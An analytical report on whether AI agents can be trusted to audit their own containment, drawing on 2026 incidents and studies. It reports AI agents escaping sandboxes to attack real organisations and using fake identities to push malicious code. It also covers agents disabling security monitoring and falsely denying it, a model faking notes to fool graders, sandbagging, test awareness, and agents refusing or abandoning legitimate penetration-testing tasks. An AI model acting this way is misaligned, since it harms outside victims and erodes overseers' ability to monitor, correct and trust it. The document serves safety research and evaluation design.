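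OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and, by the day after it started, had found three incidents across six runs. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April.

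Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. According to the prompts, these had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and they had not noticed either. In one incident, a public software registry's automatic defences removed a malicious package about an hour after a model uploaded it, but this did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the misconfiguration.

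Models did much of the searching, and according to Anthropic's later assessment, the first review relied on an agentic search that missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August, while gathering files for an investigation by METR that had not yet begun, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. The terms Anthropic describes for METR's investigation are broader than those at OpenAI. They give METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

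The first search found three of the four incidents Anthropic now knows about, or six of the seven runs. It missed the fourth because it did not include the relevant transcripts.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure what share of incidents the search catches. A search that caught only half of all incidents is unlikely, since it would find all four just 6% of the time (0.5⁴), but one that caught 80% would find them 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four incidents when it designed the search, which may have made them easier to find than others.

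In one of these incidents, the internal research model came closest to auditing itself. It spent a significant amount of time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet. It recognised its mistake and stopped only after it had broken into a company's system. The model had found the gap in its containment but dismissed it, because its prompt ruled out such a gap and its task was easier to continue if the prompt was true.

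Context may have contributed to this kind of error. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to identify the system as real when Anthropic showed them the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding context. A fresh session made almost no difference in Song's experiment, but the reviewer there had no unfinished task that depended on its answer.

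Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's arguments led them to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The later assessment withdraws that judgment as too reliant on Claude's stated beliefs.

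### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would, but the agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox. The containment failed because the environment allowed these actions and nobody was watching what the agents did.

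On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They then used automated scans and expert reading to find the rest of the 19 actions. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and acknowledges that such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner.

Outsiders limited the damage. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

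### How late, and what nobody noticed

| What happened | Began | Who noticed | Time until noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents took control of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring and responders | 1 day to an alert, 9 days to a full diagnosis |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | About 4 days |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | About 3 months for the earliest |
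| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, gathering files for METR | About 7 months |
| Agents went out of scope in AISI's test | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring | 3 days |

The failures were discovered fastest where somebody was monitoring a live network, and the delays were longest where the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had read. In every case, the discovery came only after agents had misused the environment. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet before the tests began could have exposed its problem earlier.

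The table lists only failures that were discovered, and one discovery often led to another. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an attack, and OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face because Hugging Face had been monitoring its own systems. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests and broken into a real website (OpenAI, 2026). An organisation that has never searched its transcripts has no incidents to report, even if some have occurred. Failures that cause visible disruption are also easier to find. OpenAI's responders discovered the takeover of the package server after the agents had crashed it.

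The tests also gave agents an unusual incentive to look for security flaws. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on OpenAI's message board. Agents that could not succeed within the rules kept searching for a way around them. The flaws they found show what models can discover with a strong incentive and a lot of time. An agent that spends a few minutes on a routine self-audit may find far less.

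Customer products have safeguards that these tests lacked. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its Codex product reduced agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Those experiments measured how often agents exploit security holes, so they don't show how common such holes are in deployments. An agent that attacks less often would do less harm in a customer's sandbox, but it would also set off fewer of the alarms that exposed the holes in 2026.

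## OpenAI's tests of its own containment

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI strengthened the environments in which it trains and evaluates models, then had its own models attack those environments. This is the most direct public case of models testing their own containment. A model escaped in September, between two rounds of testing, which provides some evidence of how effective the earlier round was.

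*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox before it failed in July, but does not say who did the testing or how.

### The August pause

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. The pause applied to the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI says that during the pause it "further hardened and red-teamed" its research environments and extended its monitoring. Smaller training runs, evaluations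 and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI has not said publicly who did the red-teaming in August, exactly what it covered or what it found. The best evidence is in the technical report on the July incident, where OpenAI says it was conducting initial assessments through its existing security and red-team processes. It had also used its own models to search key infrastructure for vulnerabilities, but was still working towards continuous red-teaming by agents. If OpenAI's staff did most of the August testing, anything the tests missed is evidence against ordinary security testing at least as much as against testing by agents.

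OpenAI did not name an outside tester of the new containment in either of its two August posts. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's account of the July incident, but that is different from testing the containment. The repairs went through OpenAI's safety governance process, which includes an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

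The August post describes two safeguards. The first is a set of new network controls, designed so that an intruder who took over one training job or one supporting service still could not reach the internet. OpenAI was still rolling these controls out, and many jobs involving its upcoming Astra model stayed paused until they met the new standard. The second is a monitoring system that examines models' internal activity, reasoning and actions, and uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

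### The breach on 20 September

About a month later, an internal research model gained limited access to the live internet during training. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that the model was looking for information about a person when it discovered that it could communicate with an outside chatbot. A misconfiguration in OpenAI's network filtering had left the route open. Monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first unauthorised connection.

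Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended. The response was slower than the August rule allowed. If the alert was of the most serious kind and reached staff as soon as monitoring detected the activity, the pause was due about 45 minutes after the first connection, but the run continued for roughly another hour and three quarters. The public accounts don't explain the delay.

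The August testing could have failed to prevent this in at least three ways. The testers may have examined the filter and missed the mistake, or they may never have tested that part of the network. Somebody may also have introduced the mistake afterwards. OpenAI had warned about this last possibility in its technical report, noting that production environments change rapidly and that several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap. If that happened, a clean report in August could have been correct when the testers wrote it but wrong by September.

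Whichever explanation is right, the August testing did not establish that the research environment was sealed off from the internet. If the misconfigured filter was the only weakness behind the breach, the second layer of protection either was missing or had the same gap. The affected run may not yet have had all the new controls, and OpenAI's published statements don't settle this.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it is harder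 to argue rigorously about AI models than about the systems in those industries.

A safety case for containment would have to support a claim such as "no training job can reach the live internet". Much of the evidence would be clean reports from tests in which nobody found a way out, so the safety case would be only as strong as the testers' recall, meaning the share of existing escape routes they find.

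The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from November.

### The exercise reported in October

*Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes the company's new offline training environment and a large exercise in which its strongest models attacked the environment's boundaries. DIGIT reports that OpenAI deployed teams of agents and used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The agents' goals were to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries, and communicate between environments that were supposed to be isolated from each other. In some cases OpenAI gave them source code and technical documentation.

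The agents made progress on all three goals:

| Goal | What the agents found |
|---|---|
| Cross internal boundaries | Previously unknown flaws in isolation software, which they combined to escape from lightweight virtual machines, and weaknesses in services such as authentication, logging and monitoring |
| Reach the internet | Vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that provided limited internet connectivity |
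| Communicate between isolated environments | Several unintended channels, most of them slow and hard to exploit |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that keeps its contents separate from the real computer it runs on. After July, OpenAI had required high-risk code to run in virtual machines, so the agents broke through one of the main fixes. The weaknesses in logging and monitoring are also worrying, because monitoring caught the September breach. An agent that could interfere with monitoring might escape and delay the alarm.

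OpenAI responded with software patches, tighter network restrictions and more monitoring. It also worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Moby/Docker, three widely used open-source projects, to fix flaws that the agents had found. People outside the company therefore had a chance to confirm some of the findings, but the only evidence for flaws in OpenAI's private services is OpenAI's own account.

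Other tests support the conclusion that agents can find such flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that in expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, and used some of them to escape the browser's sandbox. The security firm Trail of Bits reported in August 2026 that agents could find flaws in isolation software. On SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from March 2026, models could also escape sandboxes that contained weaknesses.

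The agents in OpenAI's exercise were explicitly told to break out, so their success doesn't show how often a model would try to do so during ordinary work. They also had access to source code, which most contained models lack. Some of the flaws they found might have been very hard to discover from inside a sandbox without the code. This access also makes the cases where they found nothing more informative, because an attacker without the code would probably have done worse.

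### How many flaws the agents missed

The exercise provides good evidence that agents find real flaws, which engineers can then confirm and fix. It provides much less evidence about the flaws that remain, because there is no public count of those the agents missed. OpenAI also chose the targets and wrote the report.

In the autumn, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of the shared services that remained in OpenAI's research environment, which suggests that the earlier testing had missed a lot. OpenAI said in August that it had removed potentially vulnerable shared services, so it had presumably decided to keep the ones that remained. Some of the vulnerabilities may have been minor or new, and the August testers may not have examined every service. But thorough testing of these services in August should have left less to find.

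The high rate of flaws also makes a pass weaker evidence that a service is secure. If 90% of the services had a serious flaw and the agents caught 95% of the flawed ones, a service that passed would still have a 31% chance of a serious flaw. OpenAI could reduce that risk by removing services, and it has since moved frontier training offline.

However, a single later breach doesn't prove that testing was careless. If a tester has an independent 95% chance of catching each flaw, the chance of catching all of *n* flaws is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 flaws and 8% for 50. Even a very good tester will usually miss at least one flaw in a large system, and a contained model may need only one to escape.

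OpenAI wants several layers of protection so that no single missed flaw is enough for an escape. If an escape requires getting through three layers, and each has a 10% chance of containing a missed flaw, the chance that all three do is 0.1% when the misses are independent. The chance is higher when the same model tests every layer and tends to miss the same kinds of flaw in each. OpenAI says security controls must be independent of one another, and the same reasoning applies to their testers.

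OpenAI could estimate the missing number by planting known flaws in a copy of the environment and counting how many the agents find. The estimate would be too optimistic if the planted flaws were easier to find than the natural ones.

Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total number of flaws by comparing the results of two separate teams. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same ones, the estimated total is *ab* / *c*. Suppose an environment has 60 flaws and each team finds 30. If their findings are independent, the expected overlap is 15, which gives the correct total of 60 (30 × 30 / 15).

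If shared blind spots raise the overlap to 20, the estimate falls to 45. The teams have found 40 different flaws between them, so they appear to have missed 5 when they have really missed 20. An overlap of 20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, the same as between the two different models in Song's best pair. Teams of copies of one model could easily have a higher correlation. To get a useful estimate, OpenAI would need at least one team that works very differently from the others, such as human testers or another developer's model.

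### Continual testing

In its November statement, OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. It has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

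Continual testing is a sensible response to one possible explanation for what happened in September, because it might catch a filter that somebody misconfigured after a test in August. The 35-second limit starts only when somebody gives the order, and on 20 September more than two hours passed between detection and the end of the run. If staff spent most of that time deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little of it.

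In its August post, OpenAI says it expects models "to soon drive most security work", including defence against other models. Its main argument is that safeguards will then improve along with the models they contain. It also says organisations should have their own agents continuously try to break the properties that a system must always have. These can be specific, such as that no training job can reach an outside address.

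Shared blind spots may also do less damage here than in code review. When a model tests the sandbox that holds another copy of itself, the contained copy will probably miss many of the same flaws. The test is therefore a fairly direct measure of what that model can find, which is much of what OpenAI needs to know.

The argument is weaker when the contained model gets many more attempts than the tester. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw. A test with 1,000 independent attempts would find it about 10% of the time, while 100,000 attempts over a long training run would almost certainly find it. If agents share what they learn, as they did in July, one success is enough for all of them. The model may also improve during training until it can find flaws that the tester could not.

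A contained model may also take routes that a tester wouldn't think of. The model in September found the gap while trying to look up a person. An agent told to attack a network might concentrate on complicated flaws in the isolation software and never try a simpler route that works. OpenAI could reduce this risk by also having some of its test agents do ordinary tasks under close monitoring.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, written the day before training resumed, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) criticizes how OpenAI handled problems it already knew about. Green faults the company for not acting on the May sighting of the message board. Green also says that OpenAI rebuilt the package server in July without patching an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Two weeks later, agents had administrator control of a research cluster.

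More testing by agents would not by itself fix either problem, because people already knew about both. Agents that find many new flaws also give engineers more to repair, which makes it easier to delay fixing a serious one. OpenAI's plan includes automated repair as well as testing, but the company has published little about how quickly it fixes the flaws that agents find.

Green also suspects that the known incidents are only a small part of the total, since outside investigators keep finding new traces of agents on public websites. Undetected escapes would make OpenAI's tests look better than they were, because escapes are one of the few signs of a flaw that the testers missed.

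## Conflicts of interest when an agent grades itself

A human auditor has a conflict of interest when they would lose money, work or reputation by reporting accurately. A model doesn't earn money, but its training or current task can still favour an inaccurate report. Its task may be easier to finish if a flaw stays open, and it may rate its own work too highly. The company that developed the agent also benefits commercially when the results look good, and it usually chooses both the training and the tests.

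An operator can remove the competing task by giving the audit to an agent that does nothing else. That agent may still favour work by its own model, and its developer still has a commercial interest in the result. Training that rewards finished tasks could be enough to bias an audit, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone.

### When a flaw helps with the task

Anthropic's Siren evaluation, published in November 2026, measures what agents do when a hole in their sandbox would help them with a routine task. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 weakened sandboxes, each with something useful just outside, such as a credential, a file or a service resembling the internet. The agent is never told that it may leave. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Every model is tested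 on the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios.

Anthropic ran the test on six Claude models without the safeguards it builds into its products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that Anthropic scored three things separately: reaching outside the sandbox, using what was there, and using it without any reasonable authorisation, which Anthropic calls misaligned use.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of the scenarios. For the four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5), Faisal gives a range of 21% to 32%, with misaligned use in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Misaligned use was much more common in older models, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Even if the newer models' highest rate of misaligned use is paired with their lowest rate of reaching outside, no more than about one in thirteen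 cases of reaching outside ended in misaligned use (1.6 / 21).

When an operator asks an agent to test its sandbox, the agent should try to reach outside it. The agent would undermine the audit if it found a way out, used it for its own task and then left it out of the report. Misaligned use in Siren is closer to this second case, but those agents were doing routine tasks and had not been asked for an audit.

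The wording of the task affected the rate of reaching outside more than pressure did. According to Faisal, removing deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most 6 points. When Anthropic removed wording that granted wide control of the machine or asked for a thorough search and an account of it, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points for five of the models.

This complicates self-audits, because a typical audit prompt gives the agent broad authority and tells it to search thoroughly. Such a prompt may just make the agent look in more places, as an auditor should. But if the agent also has a task to finish, the audit instructions may lead it to something useful for that task.

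### Rules and a way to report

An agent that finds a hole in its sandbox during a task can exploit it or leave it alone. Siren also tested a third option, a tool for reporting the flaw. Faisal says the tool reduced how often agents reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest drop must have come from one of the two older models, since none of the newer ones reached outside in as many as 33% of scenarios without the tool.

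Plain rules had a large effect too. Anthropic added the type of sandbox and a list of six limits to the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions. One limit required the agent to stop and say so when the task needed something it had not been given. These additions alone made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. For the four newer models, the resulting rate was reported as about 2% or less.

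Anthropic then combined the rules and the reporting tool with auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. The models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Much of the behaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the agent has clear limits and an acceptable way to stop. This is encouraging, because operators can easily provide both. But a drop in how often agents go outside their limits doesn't measure how many flaws they reported. An agent that noticed a flaw, left it alone and said nothing would be safe to run and would improve the score as much as one that reported it, but it would be no use as an auditor.

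Rules that keep an agent inside its sandbox could make an audit worse. If the agent stops at the first sign of a boundary, it won't find out whether the boundary holds. An operator probably needs to give the agent separate instructions for audits, such as permission to test whether it can reach four named files by any route, but not to use anything in them.

Anthropic's own test environments show why a reporting route could be useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various misconfigurations, though none of these led to systems outside the sandbox being compromised. If the models had reported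 the misconfigurations when they came across them, Anthropic might not have needed to search the transcripts to learn about them.

### False statements about finished work

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened safety monitoring during coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team, and another removed a monitoring integration and then told the user that it had not. Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not count the incidents among its most severe.

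OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks and were not trying to escape oversight, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Over-persistence explains the removal of the monitor better than it explains the denial. The agent may have lost track of what it had changed, described the work as it was supposed to look, or knowingly said something false. Each case might need different retraining, but the user would have received the same false assurance.

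The denial is the closest of these cases to a misleading self-audit, because the agent made a claim about a security control in its own work. A person could easily disprove that claim by looking for the monitor in the code, but most of what a clean report covers is harder to check.

A second model may not solve the problem if it relies on the first model's account. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that another OpenAI model had tried to trick AI graders with fake notes. An operator who has one model grade another's audit should therefore give the grader the settings and command logs, and treat the auditor's notes as claims to check.

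### Favouring its own work

Research on self-preference began with more ordinary writing than security reports. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge summaries of news articles. GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models also favoured them more.

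However, a model can overrate familiar work without recognising it. The graders studied by Kim and colleagues accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The grader and the author make the same mistake, so hiding the author's name would not fix the problem, even though it looks like favouritism.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a more recent test of self-preference. Anthropic labelled transcripts as the work of Claude or of another model, then checked whether the label changed the grade. In some runs, it also reminded the grading model that it was Claude. After controlling for the transcripts' contents, Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had only a small bias towards their own work.

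The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this test could miss the bias. If Opus can tell who wrote a transcript from the text itself, a false label won't hide the author, and the bias could be present under both labels. The work by Panickssery and colleagues suggests this is possible, but doesn't show that Opus was doing it. A stronger test would have a third party rewrite the transcripts in a common style before grading, though a model might still recognise the author's characteristic decisions.

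These results cover summaries, exam answers and graded transcripts, not security findings, and none measures whether a model withholds a flaw from a report on its own deployment. The closest evidence is the *SPLASH* experiment, where the outside auditor did better than models judging their own code, but seemingly mostly because it was more capable.

If self-preference affects audits, it may distort severity ratings more than it causes omissions. An agent can report every flaw it found and still make the deployment look safe by rating a serious flaw as minor. Researchers could test for this by having a model audit the same misconfigured sandbox several times, attributing the configuration to the model itself, a rival model or a human engineer, and comparing the ratings.

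### A model that helped to test itself

The Opus 4.6 system card also says that Anthropic used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model (one with goals its developer did not intend) could use such access to influence how its capabilities are measured. It expects the risk to grow as models improve and schedules stay tight, because "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

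Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant this time because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It says it is monitoring the problem and developing mitigations.

Critics reply that the second reason is circular. If the model helped build and repair the tests, a lack of evidence from those tests is less reassuring than usual. thezvi asks more generally how anyone can trust the evaluation if Claude is always evaluating Claude.

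The evaluation was only partly circular, because Anthropic also reviewed training data, studied Opus 4.6's internal activity and collected reports from staff who had used it. Outsiders tested it too, although AISI had only three working days with an early version. To hide a dangerous goal from all of these checks, the model would have had to influence many kinds of evidence, and nobody has presented evidence that it tried. The objection still applies to any test whose code the model changed, if no person understood the change.

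Both of Anthropic's reasons also concern sabotage, but a well-meaning model can damage a test by accident, for example by fixing a crash in a way that skips the hardest cases. Han and colleagues found that models often identify a possible vulnerability and deliver insecure code anyway, so such honest mistakes are plausible. A developer could guard against both sabotage and mistakes by rerunning some tests on a copy of the infrastructure that the model had never edited.

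Anthropic's check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, shows how a model grader's misses can go unnoticed even when people supervise it. According to thezvi, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher then reviewed its responses on the ones it had flagged. They found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. That review would expose false alarms but not sandbagging in transcripts the grader had passed. Anthropic also examined cases where scores had dropped sharply during training, and acknowledges that subtle sandbagging could easily escape an assessment like this.

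### The developer's commercial interest

A developer can influence an evaluation without altering any results by choosing which ones to re-examine. Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, which would trigger stricter safety requirements. The automated tests had become too easy to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Eleven respondents initially said that such a replacement was unlikely even with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. Three said it was likely with those improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. All five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the final count was zero out of 16. thezvi wonders whether the follow-up in effect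 reminded them how important it was not to say yes.

Anthropic had a sensible reason to ask, and the corrections may all have been right. But if it followed up only on the answers that threatened the release, its corrections could only reduce the number of such answers, and any mistakes among the eleven reassuring answers would remain. The same bias can arise in a security audit when staff scrutinise every reported flaw but accept every clean report.

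The strongest evidence against a simple cover-up is that the developers have published bad results about their own models. Anthropic reported the 25.8% figure for Mythos 5, and OpenAI disclosed an agent's false denial. But outsiders can't tell what share of their bad results the companies publish. Siren also presents the newest models as a large improvement on older ones, which helps sales whether or not it is true.

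Commercial interest can also favour a thorough search, because a developer whose agents run on customers' machines would rather find a flaw before an attacker does. The developer has less reason to announce the flaws it finds, so an internal audit could be honest while the published version leaves out a lot.

### How much misreporting would matter

These cases show that models sometimes misstate what they have done, but not how often an agent would do so in a security audit. OpenAI's two October incidents came from internal coding work, and nobody has published the number of similar jobs that went well. Siren has a known number of scenarios, but it measured excursions rather than omissions from a report.

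A tester would have to withhold findings often before a clean report became much less reliable. In the earlier example, the tester has 80% recall, half of all deployments have a serious flaw, and a clean report leaves a 16.7% chance of one. If the tester also withheld findings 1.6% of the time, the rate at which the worst of the newer Claude models committed misaligned use in Siren, that chance would rise only to 17.5%. At Mythos 5's rate of 25.8%, it would rise to 28.9%.

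The Siren rates give only a rough sense of scale here, because withholding a finding is different from using one. But they suggest that the flaws newer models miss may be a bigger problem than the flaws they hide. An operator with one of these models would gain more from raising its recall to 90% than from eliminating a 1.6% omission rate.

That conclusion assumes that omissions are spread evenly over all flaws, and a conflict of interest gives reason to doubt that. An agent might report every flaw except those that help with its task. If those were 2% of all flaws, the agent would look very honest on average, but a clean report would be no evidence that the flaws it was most likely to use were absent. Giving the audit to an agent with no other task would address this. It would also avoid some of the confusion that can build up during a long task, as when Mythos 5 mistook a real system for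 a simulation.

Researchers could measure how a competing task affects an agent's reporting by comparing two groups of audits. Both groups would use sandboxes with the same planted flaws, but the flaws would help the agent with another task in only one group. The researchers would then compare each report with the agent's full record of actions to separate flaws it missed from flaws it found but didn't report. The experiment would have to be fairly large to detect rare omissions. If an agent withheld a finding in 1% of audits, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 independent audits included no omissions (0.99³⁰⁰).

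### Agents that recognise a test

Such an experiment would also have to account for test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is in an evaluation. If an agent reports more honestly when it recognises a test, the measured rate of misreporting will be too low. Suppose it withholds 10% of its findings in ordinary use and none when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 1%.

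Models have been good at recognising tests for some time. The Decoder describes a study by the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. In it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced, scored 0.95 out of 1 at telling tests from real tasks in agentic scenarios. In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and worked to get around it.

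Opus 4.6 said less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but Anthropic doesn't take this as proof that it noticed less. Analyses by Anthropic and outside testers suggested that the model could often distinguish evaluations from real use without saying so. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with this awareness, some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, increased modestly, while most other results changed little. According to thezvi, Apollo saw so much explicit test awareness in Opus 4.6 that it could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had.

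Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, whom thezvi quotes, is less worried. Krier thinks models are probably picking up on language and components that many tests share. If so, better tests should help, and there is some evidence that they do. Four models from 2025, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, could not reliably tell realistic simulated coding sessions from real ones.

After the July incident at AISI, AISI and Anthropic found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the training explanation, though that explanation may still be right. 杨 says that Anthropic also hasn't fully established why the newer models did better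 in Siren, though the company thinks training on boundaries may have contributed.

An operator can avoid part of this problem by occasionally planting a known flaw in a copy of the real deployment and requesting the usual audit without announcing a test. The agent would see its normal files, tools and instructions, with few of the clues that artificial scenarios share. If the agent's report omitted the flaw, the operator could check the record of its actions to see whether it had found the flaw.

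## Self-testing compared with human and outside testers

An operator who doubts an agent's audit of its own deployment can hire people to test the deployment, bring in an outside agent, or rely on the developer's tests. Ideally, the operator would know how many flaws each finds in the same system. Researchers have compared people with agents on a live network, and two developers have compared people with attackers built from their own models. However, few of the targets in these comparisons were agent deployments.

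### Professionals and agents on a live network

The most realistic comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan had ten security professionals and several agents test a large university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines. They gave the professionals student-level accounts, paid them $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

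Testers earned points for how hard a flaw was to detect and exploit, plus 1 to 8 points for its severity. A tester who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it received a small deduction instead of the exploitation points. The formula has no separate penalty for false alarms.

| Tester | Reported | Valid | Precision | Score | Rank of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
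| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 97% | 61.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

The better ARTEMIS configuration used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It placed second and would have placed third on the number of valid findings alone, so its high rank doesn't depend much on the scoring rule. The software around the model mattered as well as the model itself. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals in ARTEMIS but finished last in CyAgent, an existing research agent.

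Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and a research system called MAPTA refused the task, and another, Incalmo, stalled while still exploring the network. ARTEMIS, which used the same models as the two that refused, never did so. An operator who saw only that an agent had finished and listed no flaws could mistake a refusal for a clean report. Codex didn't refuse, but it declared the task done in under 20 minutes.

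### How much the professionals missed

The ten professionals found 49 different valid flaws between them. Their individual totals add up to 69, so only 20 findings were repeats. Lin and colleagues say that most of the professionals found the same two flaws, while most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people.

They also mention one flaw that eight professionals found and another that six found. If these are the two common ones, and no other flaw had more than two finders, then 39 flaws had a single finder and 8 had two. On those assumptions, two professionals shared only about one flaw on average.

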